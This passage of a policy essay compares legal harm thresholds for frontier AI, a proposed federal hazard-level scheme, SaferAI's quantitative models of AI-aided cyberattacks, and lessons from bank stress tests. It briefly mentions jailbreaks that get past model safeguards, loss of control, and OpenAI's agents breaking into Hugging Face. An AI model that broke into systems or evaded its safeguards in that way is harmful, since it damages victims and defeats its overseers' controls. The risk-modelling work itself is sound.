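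American lawmakers chose much lower figures. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage of over $1 billion. The table applies the two standards to four invented events, based only on the amount of harm and not on the laws' other conditions.

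| Event | California's law and the FRONTIER Act | Top level of the National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital agent's error seriously injures 60 patients, and none die | Yes | No |
| A pathogen kills 300 people | Yes | No |
| A pathogen kills 2,000 people | Yes | Yes |
| Gangs attack hospitals 1,000 times and cause $30 million in damage each time | No, as each incident is too small | Yes, if assessors count the wave as one event |

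The last row shows that the supposedly stricter American figures leave out the costliest harm, because they count only damage from a "single incident". A model that helps many criminals a little may do more damage than one that enables a single disaster. Developers should therefore decide how to add up damage from separate attacks, as well as where to set the limit.

A company would also be misusing the register if it included only risks at the register's top level in its threat model. The register has five levels so that the British government can compare risks, and the government prepares for many emergencies below the top one. A company that used the top level as its threshold would leave out a pathogen that kills 300 people.

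The two American texts differ in how the harm comes about. The FRONTIER Act's clause on help with developing or releasing weapons lists cyber threats alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. State hackers who direct an agent step by step against a power grid could therefore fall under the federal bill, but would probably escape the Californian definition.

OpenAI's documents are good evidence that a government can change what a developer writes about the severity of harm. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework adopts the figures in California's law, although it mentions only deaths and the law also counts serious injuries.

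It is weaker evidence that the developer has changed what it does. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold doesn't include a number of deaths, so the company could cut its severity figure from thousands of deaths to 50 without lowering the level of ability at which it adds safeguards. OpenAI also says it incorporates feedback where appropriate from groups including the US government, the European Commission and other agencies, but that doesn't show whether any of them has changed a threshold. If each developer named the government documents it used and stated what it changed as a result, governments could find out whether anyone acts on their assessments.

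### A proposal for federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have the government set the thresholds itself. The document names no author, so it is hard to judge how much support it has. It argues that AI has no common standard of measurement, so regulators can't set requirements and courts struggle to decide who is liable.

NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities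 and models, and check whether each model's safeguards match its hazard level.

The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic already borrowed from biosafety levels in the first frontier framework in 2023, but the proposal would change who sets the levels.

The comparison is imperfect because officials can categorise a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, whereas the danger of an AI model also depends on who can use it, with which tools and behind which safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards for certain malicious requests. Two equally capable models might therefore belong at different levels, and a model might have to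 move up a level after someone publishes a new jailbreak. The agencies would have to say whether a level describes a model with or without its safeguards. Otherwise, companies would still disagree on this point, as they do now, even with official labels.

Six months also looks too short for the full scale. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a similar problem with OpenAI's plan for federal rules. It found that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that do not yet exist, and that OpenAI had described several years of work in single sentences. The missing methods include ways to measure loss of control, which the hazard levels would also have to cover.

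The agencies could meet the deadline for the cyber part of the scale. The UK institute already sorts cyber tasks by difficulty, and there have been enough AI-assisted attacks to test whether a cyber scale would have rated the models involved sensibly. Biology has no comparable record of disasters, so testing a scale against real incidents would show little there. It seems more realistic to produce a provisional cyber scale in six months and the others later.

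Hazard levels would give developers a shared threat model only if officials also published the reference scenario behind each level. To place a model at the third of four cyber levels, officials must have some attack in mind, such as one by a five-person gang on an ordinary hospital. If they didn't publish that attack, companies would have to guess which abilities to test. The examiners would also see several companies' private threat models, so they could notice when one company had considered a danger that the rest had missed.

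### Delay, secrecy and politics

Governments tend to update their risk assessments slowly. The NCSC published its previous forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024, sixteen months before its successor. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it quadruples over those sixteen months. The UK institute's trends report is more than a year behind the newest models. A developer that based its thresholds on either document alone would be preparing for weaker models than its own.

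Frequent updates are a partial answer. In an August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes that the federal government develop its standards in cycles, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. But some parts of a threat model go out of date more slowly than others. A limit of 50 deaths can remain in use for decades, and criminals will have a motive to extort hospitals for as long as hospitals can pay ransoms. Governments could revise these parts occasionally and leave the capabilities of current models to continuous testing.

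Public versions of these assessments are also vague. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, but its published forecast refers only to "skilled cyber actors" and similar groups, without specifying budgets, team sizes or time. A developer could not use these descriptions to fill in a scale such as Tsinghua's. In the United States, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that officials shared an outline with a handful of technology companies. Campaigners wrote to ask for the framework's parameters, and the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the framework.

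The need to keep details from attackers doesn't justify hiding which harms the government tests for or how it reaches a decision. A company can't prepare for a test if it hasn't been briefed on it. Officials could publish these harms, the limits and a general description of the attacker, and show the sensitive steps only to people with clearance. Governments already do something similar for nuclear plants when they specify the adversary that guards must be able to stop.

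Politics is the hardest of these problems to solve. NIST wrote AI 800-1 under an executive order by President Biden, and President Trump revoked that order five days after the second draft appeared. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. China's framework describes innovation and development as the top priority. A shared library that relied on these bodies might need rewriting after an election.

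To some extent, this follows from a public mandate. If voters want their government to care more about cyberattacks and less about bias, a new government should be able to change the list of harms. It should have much less influence over findings of fact, such as whether beginners write better instructions with a model's help. Interference would be easier to see if one institution chose the harms and another established the facts. The hazard-level proposal offers narrower protection by limiting its examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions.

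That limit would not remove a bias in the intelligence itself. Agencies report on threats to their own country and seldom publish warnings about their own operations. A developer that took its list of attackers only from British and American assessments might describe Russian and Chinese hackers in detail and omit anyone working for Britain or the United States.

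## SaferAI's nine cyber risk models as a prototype library

A developer that reads the NCSC's forecast still has to estimate how often a gang that gets into a hospital's network manages to shut it down. SaferAI, the research organisation that scored companies' frameworks, has tried to supply such estimates. In December 2025 it published a method for building risk models, along with nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks. These are the most developed public attempt at reusable risk models. They are a prototype, because a shared library would also need several developers to use the models and somebody to maintain them.

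### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps. The first is to choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists of each give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues therefore drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that have been common and that AI would probably make easier.

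The second step breaks each scenario into parameters:

expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × loss per success

Separating the parameters helps because AI can add risk in several ways. It might draw new gangs into ransomware, let existing gangs attack more often, make each attack more likely to succeed, or help gangs extract larger ransoms.

The chance of success is the most complicated parameter, so the modellers divide it into stages taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, and they multiply the chances of success at each stage. If attackers can try several routes, the modellers calculate the chance that at least one works. Suppose a stolen password works 40% of the time, an unpatched server works 30% of the time, and the two are independent. A gang that can try both has a 58%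 chance of getting in (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3).

The third step is to estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. The data are poor because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so experts review each model. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that a careful expert can catch a planted error, but expert review would not catch an error that the whole field believes.

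The invented hospital figures from earlier fit this formula. Without AI, 10 gangs might make 4 attempts a year each, with a 6% chance of success and a loss of $30 million per success, or $72 million a year. Now suppose that a new model raises the number of gangs to 15, the attempts to 6 and the chance of success to 12%:

15 × 6 × 0.12 × $30 million = $324 million

The loss is 4.5 times as high. SaferAI divides the increase among the parameters in proportion to the logarithm of each one's growth factor. The better chance of success accounts for 46% of the increase, and the extra gangs and extra attempts account for 27% each. A developer could use this breakdown to decide whether to work first on blocking technical help or on detecting gangs that run many attacks at once.

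### From test scores to a range of losses

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that can inform the parameters. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and work for many models. It wanted ones that researchers respect, that are relevant to the attack and that the best models had not yet mastered. It considered about two dozen and chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a good deal for phishing.

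In the fifth step, experts link the benchmarks to the parameters. For example, they estimate how likely a gang with full access to a model is to complete a given stage if a particular task is the hardest the model can solve. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again. This is a form of Delphi study, a long-established way of collecting expert judgement.

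The last step combines the estimates. Suppose that an expert gives the following invented ranges for hospital gangs that have the new model:

| Parameter | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 3 | 6 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| Loss per success | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million | $38.3 million |

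The averages come from a standard formula, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. SaferAI uses this formula for quantities, such as the number of gangs, and a related method for probabilities. For simplicity, the example uses the formula for both.

Multiplying the most likely values gives $324 million again. This underestimates the average, because every range extends further above its most likely value than below it. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value from each range, multiplies the four values and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 12 gangs × 5 attempts × 8% × $20 million, or $96 million, and another might be 22 × 9 × 18% × $60 million, or $2.1 billion. The results average about $540 million, and their spread reflects the expert's uncertainty.

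To combine several experts' estimates, SaferAI picks one expert at random for each draw and uses only that person's numbers, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. Otherwise it draws each parameter independently, which is hard to justify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The paper reports on a workshop with 22 experts, and its co-authors include SaferAI researchers.

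The error can be large. Suppose two stages each have either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, with both values equally likely. The average chance of completing both stages is 25% if their chances are unrelated, but 34% if both depend on the same unknown ability.

The spread is also limited because it describes only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how bad a single year could be. An average of $100 million a year could mean steady damage or one $10 billion disaster per century. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately.

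### Nine models, mostly with simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In between, criminals steal data, sell passwords, flood websites with traffic and hold companies to ransom, and stronger groups sabotage infrastructure. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers go after bigger victims.

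Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single model, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight models, the estimates of AI's effect came from five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of security specialist. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

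In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the humans expected a much larger increase in total loss, in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans also made mistakes; one, for example, gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it.

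In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. An AI that had mastered both benchmarks increased the losses considerably further and also increased the uncertainty. No single parameter was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

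Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is probably in large part an artefact. The simulated experts said AI tools might slow skilled attackers down a little, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. In the hospital example, narrowing the range for the loss from $10–100 million to $20–40 million cuts the average from $38 million to $30 million, even though the best guess stays the same.

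Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models better suited to comparing risks. That is sensible, but the espionage result suggests that the models can get even the direction of a change wrong. The ransomware model for small companies deserves more trust than the other eight because people estimated its numbers.

### Benchmarks that newer models have outgrown

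When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The Cybench figure is now badly out of date. *Section 3* of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives scores on 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved them all. The BountyBench figure comes from an agent built on OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, so it is an equally poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

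Cybench therefore no longer meets SaferAI's requirements, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would get the same value for every parameter linked to it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which hid Mythos Preview's large advantage in developing exploits.

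In a public discussion of the nine models, a critic raised this point and doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about Mythos Preview's likely effects. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said they were adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks, records of how AI models work through tasks, and reports of real incidents.

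Simulated networks are more realistic, but they can go out of date just as fast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview completed every attack simulation of the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models take months to master evaluations meant to stay difficult for years. Experts must link each new indicator to the parameters again, so the most laborious step is also the one that goes out of date fastest.

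### Asking experts for the outcome directly

The same critic's more basic objection was that SaferAI could simply show experts a detailed description of a new AI model and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts would then consider effects that the formula leaves out. For example, many more gangs may take up ransomware if it becomes very profitable, and companies may spend more on defence if losses rise sharply. SaferAI's risk models keep defences fixed and treat the number of attackers as independent of their success.

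SaferAI's researchers replied that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and agree on. Two experts asked a broad question may imagine different attacks without noticing. The researchers also cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, though they acknowledged that these might not apply to AI. Defenders also could not tell from a single total which stage of an attack to work on.

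The critic answered that agreement on the parts is no advantage if experts still disagree about the total. The experts then disagree about how to combine the parts, and the modeller has settled that question for them. This seems right. SaferAI's researchers defended breaking the risk into steps, but they conceded that their models are static and so don't capture how attackers and defenders would react as attacks succeed. They called this a major drawback, though they doubted that experts who estimated the total directly would account for these reactions any better.

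GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from July 2026, comes closer to the direct approach. A worm is malware that spreads between computers by itself. In a small pilot survey, GovAI asked security experts and successful forecasters to suppose that AI had made it widely possible to write the necessary exploits. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

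The survey gives a probability for an extreme event, a kind of event that SaferAI's models do not handle well. But it assumes an ability that a developer would still have to test for, and it can't be used to convert a lower test score into a smaller risk. The two methods would work well together, and SaferAI would like to ask for totals too, to find where its detailed models are unrealistic.

Nobody has yet properly tested either method against events, but Murray and colleagues offer one prediction that could fail. In one of their models, once AI masters BountyBench, each ransomware gang carries out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft, and security companies should notice the rise. If they don't, something in the model is probably wrong, although better defences could also explain it.

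### A threshold stated as a probability

SaferAI's models estimate a loss but do not determine how much is too much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They object that developers' cyber thresholds are mostly yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the line counts as safe. They would rather estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat exceeds a set limit and track how that probability changes.

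The Berkeley proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others, with probabilities attached. SaferAI also uses these networks, mainly to organise its multiplications. The Berkeley proposal emphasises the wider system, including defences, and revising estimates as evidence arrives more than SaferAI does.

Suppose that a company sees a 20% chance that its model makes phishing much more effective. It runs a test that would be positive 80% of the time if this were true and 10% of the time if it were not. After a positive result, the chance rises to 67%:

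(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

A cut-off would have recorded only that the model failed the test.

This flexibility can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no influences needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024, for which there is hardly any data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it cannot easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The Berkeley paper illustrates its approach with phishing, whereas SaferAI has nine cyber risk models, so SaferAI's approach is more fully worked out.

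SaferAI's models would still be a risky basis for a legal limit. Jackson and colleagues' workshop report notes that a set of selected scenarios may work as a lower bound on risk, because it omits other dangers. The nine expected losses could therefore add up to less than the limit while the total risk exceeded it. The models are safer to use for ranking countermeasures, because two of them could give very different damage estimates and still show the same countermeasure preventing most of the damage.

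### What another developer could reuse

The table sorts the parts of SaferAI's models by how much work they would leave to a second developer.

| Part | Reusable? | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and attack stages | Yes | Little, for similar attacks |
| List of scenarios | As a starting point | Looking for missing attacks |
| Estimates without AI | Largely, as a fixed baseline | Correcting errors as better data appear |
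| Link from test scores to parameters | Only with the same benchmarks | New expert estimates for harder tests |
| The AI model's abilities | No | Testing the model |
| Attackers' access to those abilities | No | Estimating how often safeguards fail |

SaferAI's ransomware models come closest to the hospital case, but they begin with a flaw in internet-facing software, while the gang begins with a stolen password. A developer could replace that stage and keep most of the others, but would also need a separate measure of patient injuries, because the nine models measure harm only in dollars.

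The last row of the table could matter most in a release decision. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, and suggests multiplying the added loss by the chance that they get it. In the simple hospital calculation, full access adds $252 million a year. If safeguards leave each gang a 10% chance of access, the added loss is roughly $25 million, and with a 50% chance it is $126 million. Only the developer can measure this chance well, and it has a motive to choose a low number.

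Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop likewise suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well. But people who share a structure can all miss the same attacks. None of the nine scenarios involves a worm or an AI agent that attacks without human direction. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured familiar attacks, and argue that new kinds would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months later, though one incident doesn't refute a claim about total losses.

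Other groups can fill some of these gaps. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists its worm study alongside a report on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. To be catastrophic, such an attack would have to cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Reuse is harder outside cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of ATT&CK for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

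A shared library would save some money, but it would mainly save experts' time. SaferAI estimated that having human experts assess one scenario costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks, which any frontier developer could manage. People who understand both AI and cyberattacks are much scarcer, as the nine acceptances from 43 invitations suggest. If a dozen companies each ran their own study, they would probably ask many of the same people, so their results would be less independent than they seemed.

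## Bank stress tests with one scenario for every bank

No AI developer has to use SaferAI's risk models, but after the 2008 financial crisis banking regulators made one scenario compulsory for many banks at once. In a supervisory stress test, a financial authority describes an imaginary recession as the reference scenario, and either the authority or the banks calculate how much each bank would lose in it. In the United States, the large banks also share a risk model, because the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), does the calculation for all of them.

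### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The test helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The weight is zero for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans, as Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains. A bank with $100 billion in mortgages and $50 billion in corporate loans therefore has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets. If it has $12 billion of capital, its ratio is 12%.

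The Fed begins by publishing a "severely adverse" scenario. The Federal Reserve (2026) used these main figures in its two latest tests:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |

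The design is countercyclical, meaning the shock is larger when the economy is doing well. Unemployment starts at about 4.1% in the 2025 scenario and 4.5% in the 2026 one, so it rises less in the 2026 scenario.

The banks then send the Fed data on their finances and risks, and the Fed's models project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks' projected losses totaled nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%, and every bank stayed above the required minimum of 4.5%.

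Finally, the Fed turns each bank's result into a stress capital buffer:

buffer = largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends, but at least 2.5%

If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test and dividends lower it by another 0.7, its buffer is 3.7%. Adding the fixed minimum of 4.5% brings its total requirement to 8.2%. (The eight largest and most connected banks must hold more.) For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, each percentage point is $5 billion in capital, so even a small error in a Fed model can be expensive.

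The 2026 test had no such effect. In February the Fed had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, while it considered public comments on its models.

### The limits of one recession

The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in the 2026 stress test, compared with 2.8 in 2024. This was the smallest fall since the buffer began in 2020. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the improvement to higher projected revenue rather than lower losses, because banks earn more when interest rates are high. High rates also reduce the value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, but the capital ratio only partly reflects this.

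The scenario also assumes that interest rates fall when unemployment rises, so it excludes a recession in which prices keep rising and the Fed keeps rates high. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The Fed did not yet include that bank in its test, but a scenario with falling rates would have been a poor way to find the problem.

Feldberg (2024) told a House subcommittee that crises tend to come from unexpected places and that the Fed should therefore use several scenarios. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) likewise considers one scenario too few to cover the relevant risks. Several scenarios cost more to run and make it harder to rank banks, since one bank may do best in a property crash and another when rates rise. A regulator can still rank banks by their worst results.

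The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, gives banks a common scenario and a detailed method, but the banks calculate the losses with their own models. Supervisors then challenge results that look too favourable. An error in one bank's mortgage model affects only that bank, whereas an error in the Fed's can affect all 32. But European banks have a motive to choose lenient models. Neither arrangement protects against a badly chosen scenario.

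The Systemic Risk Centre recommends running both kinds of test at the same time, so supervisors can investigate any differences in the results. The United States has moved away from this. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reforms to the Fed's test reduced the pressure on most banks to produce their own figures.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

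American regulators had tried a stress test before the crisis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies with a special public role, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages by mid-2008. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and instructed it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, three prominent economists put the companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

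Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both met the test's requirement, by their own reported figures, in all 24 quarters that it was in force. Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that it had only just met the requirement in 2003. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, which eventually received $187.5 billion in public money.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and it never updated the estimates. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as its model predicted.

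One reason was that large loans had become much riskier. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter with the data available at the time, and this alone halved its errors during the housing crash. They then added data such as credit scores, local unemployment and local house prices. The table compares the three versions, all with OFHEO's own scenario. The legal minimum for this kind of risk was 0.45% of the loans.

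| Version of the model | When projected losses passed the minimum | Projected losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's, never updated | Third quarter of 2008, when the government took over | 0.51% |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Updated, with additional data | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The scenario was too mild as well. OFHEO used the path of house prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, in which prices fell 11% from their peak. In the actual crash, they fell 18% nationally. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for this alone, since almost nobody expected such a crash and a test that prevents every possible failure might cost more than it saves. They do criticise the scenario's timing, because prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new borrowers are increasingly likely to default. With the real path of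 prices and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a shortage of capital in 2006, about two years before the takeover.

Even this improved test had a serious flaw, because it covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. According to the improved test, the companies could have survived with no capital at all if the same crash had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues rightly find implausible. OFHEO had left out future loans because it would have had to guess their number and risk.

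OFHEO failed to update the model for legal and political reasons. The law required it to make the test specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat. OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter in a formal regulation, which made changes slow and laborious. The companies also spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In 2005, while OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget came with a condition that its director be replaced.

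Frame and colleagues conclude that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise, gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management, and would have let them take risks that the model did not capture well. The study carefully measures the model's errors, but not how far the companies adapted their business to the test.

### The dispute over publishing the Fed's models

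The Fed kept many details of its own models secret to stop banks from adapting to them. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* points out that this leaves banks unsure what drives their projected losses. Covas (2024), in testimony to the same House subcommittee, called the models inaccurate and opaque, and complained that the Fed changed its tests every year without public comment. An error can cost a bank billions of dollars, so it is reasonable for the bank to want to check the calculation, and outsiders who find a mistake improve the test for everyone.

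But a bank that finds a mistake in its favour can exploit it. Suppose that loans to shopping centres and investment funds would both lose 8% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts only 3% for the funds. A bank can then cut its projected losses by $500 million by moving $10 billion of loans from shopping centres to funds, without becoming any safer.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, considers this danger overstated. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports an argument that supervisors could also guard against it through regular examinations. Examiners would probably notice if one bank suddenly changed its lending, but would find it harder to object if thirty banks each made a small, sensible-looking change.

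In December 2024 the Fed announced plans to revise the test, and banking groups sued that month to make it more open. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it voted 6–1 to propose publishing its models and scenarios every year and inviting comments on important changes to the models (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025).

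The banks largely won. On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the reforms by another 6–1 vote, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. In a small step towards several scenarios, banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss.

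Averaging results over two years delays increases in capital requirements when risks are growing. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from 2 to 4 percentage points and stays there, the two-year average is only 3 in the first year, so the bank has an extra year before it must hold the full amount.

Michael Barr, the only Fed governor to vote against the reforms, opposed public comment on the models from the start. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) argued that public comment would make the tests "stagnate" and that the decision to freeze the banks' buffers showed this was already happening. The Fed did leave its models largely unchanged in 2026 because they were out for comment. But a one-year delay is far less serious than OFHEO's failure to update, and the Fed can still revise its models under the new rules.

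Barr objects more to the procedure than to publication itself. Once a model is published, banks can exploit its mistakes. The procedure causes a separate problem if it prevents the regulator from changing the model quickly, because the model then goes out of date. If the law allowed it, a regulator could publish every equation and still update them each quarter.

### Banks that grow alike, and tests that start from failure

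Banks that adapt to the same model may also become more alike. The economists Keshav Dogra and Keeyoung Rhee studied this in a theoretical paper on stress tests and "model monoculture", the reliance of a whole industry on one model. They assume that a regulator's model is imperfect and labels some healthy banks as risky. Because investors react to the published results, banks prefer portfolios that the model rates as safe, even if others would be just as sound. If the model is wrong about the popular portfolio, many banks get into trouble together.

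For example, suppose there are two kinds of loan, and each has a 5% chance per year of going so badly that it ruins any bank that specialises in it. If half the banks choose each kind and the two risks are independent, the chance that all the banks fail in the same year is 0.25%. If every bank chooses the same kind, the chance is 5%, twenty times as high. Each bank's own risk is 5% in both cases, so a test that examines banks one by one would not reveal the difference.

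Keeping the model secret only partly prevents this, because banks can learn from earlier results. The Risk.net article describes research suggesting that predictable results encourage banks to arrange their balance sheets to suit the test and neglect risks that are harder to detect.

Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, found that tested American banks became increasingly similar in their exposure to risk after yearly stress tests began, while untested banks and other companies did not. But the tested banks are larger, and governments imposed other new rules on large banks after the crisis, so the effect of the tests is hard to isolate.

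Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it to look for weaknesses instead, 鲍 reports. Banks would gain less by adapting to the Fed's model, but the Fed would lose a fairly objective reason for making a bank hold more capital.

In a reverse stress test, which the Systemic Risk Centre also recommends, each bank assumes that it has failed and searches for events that could have caused the failure, instead of working from a common scenario. In the Fed's 2026 scenario, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, but it would have to fall by 8.3 points to reach the legal minimum. In a reverse test, banks look for events that could cause a fall that large. One bank might find that it would fail if property prices crashed and its biggest trading partner failed, while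 another might find that high interest rates and a rush of withdrawals would be enough. The search still depends on what each bank's staff can imagine, but different banks are less likely to overlook the same events.

### What AI developers could copy

A regulator could fairly easily issue one reference scenario to every AI developer. The European arrangement, in which banks run the tests themselves, would probably suit AI better at first, because developers know their own models best and few governments could test all of them. But developers would have the same motive as European banks to choose lenient methods, so the regulator would need enough access to repeat some of the tests.

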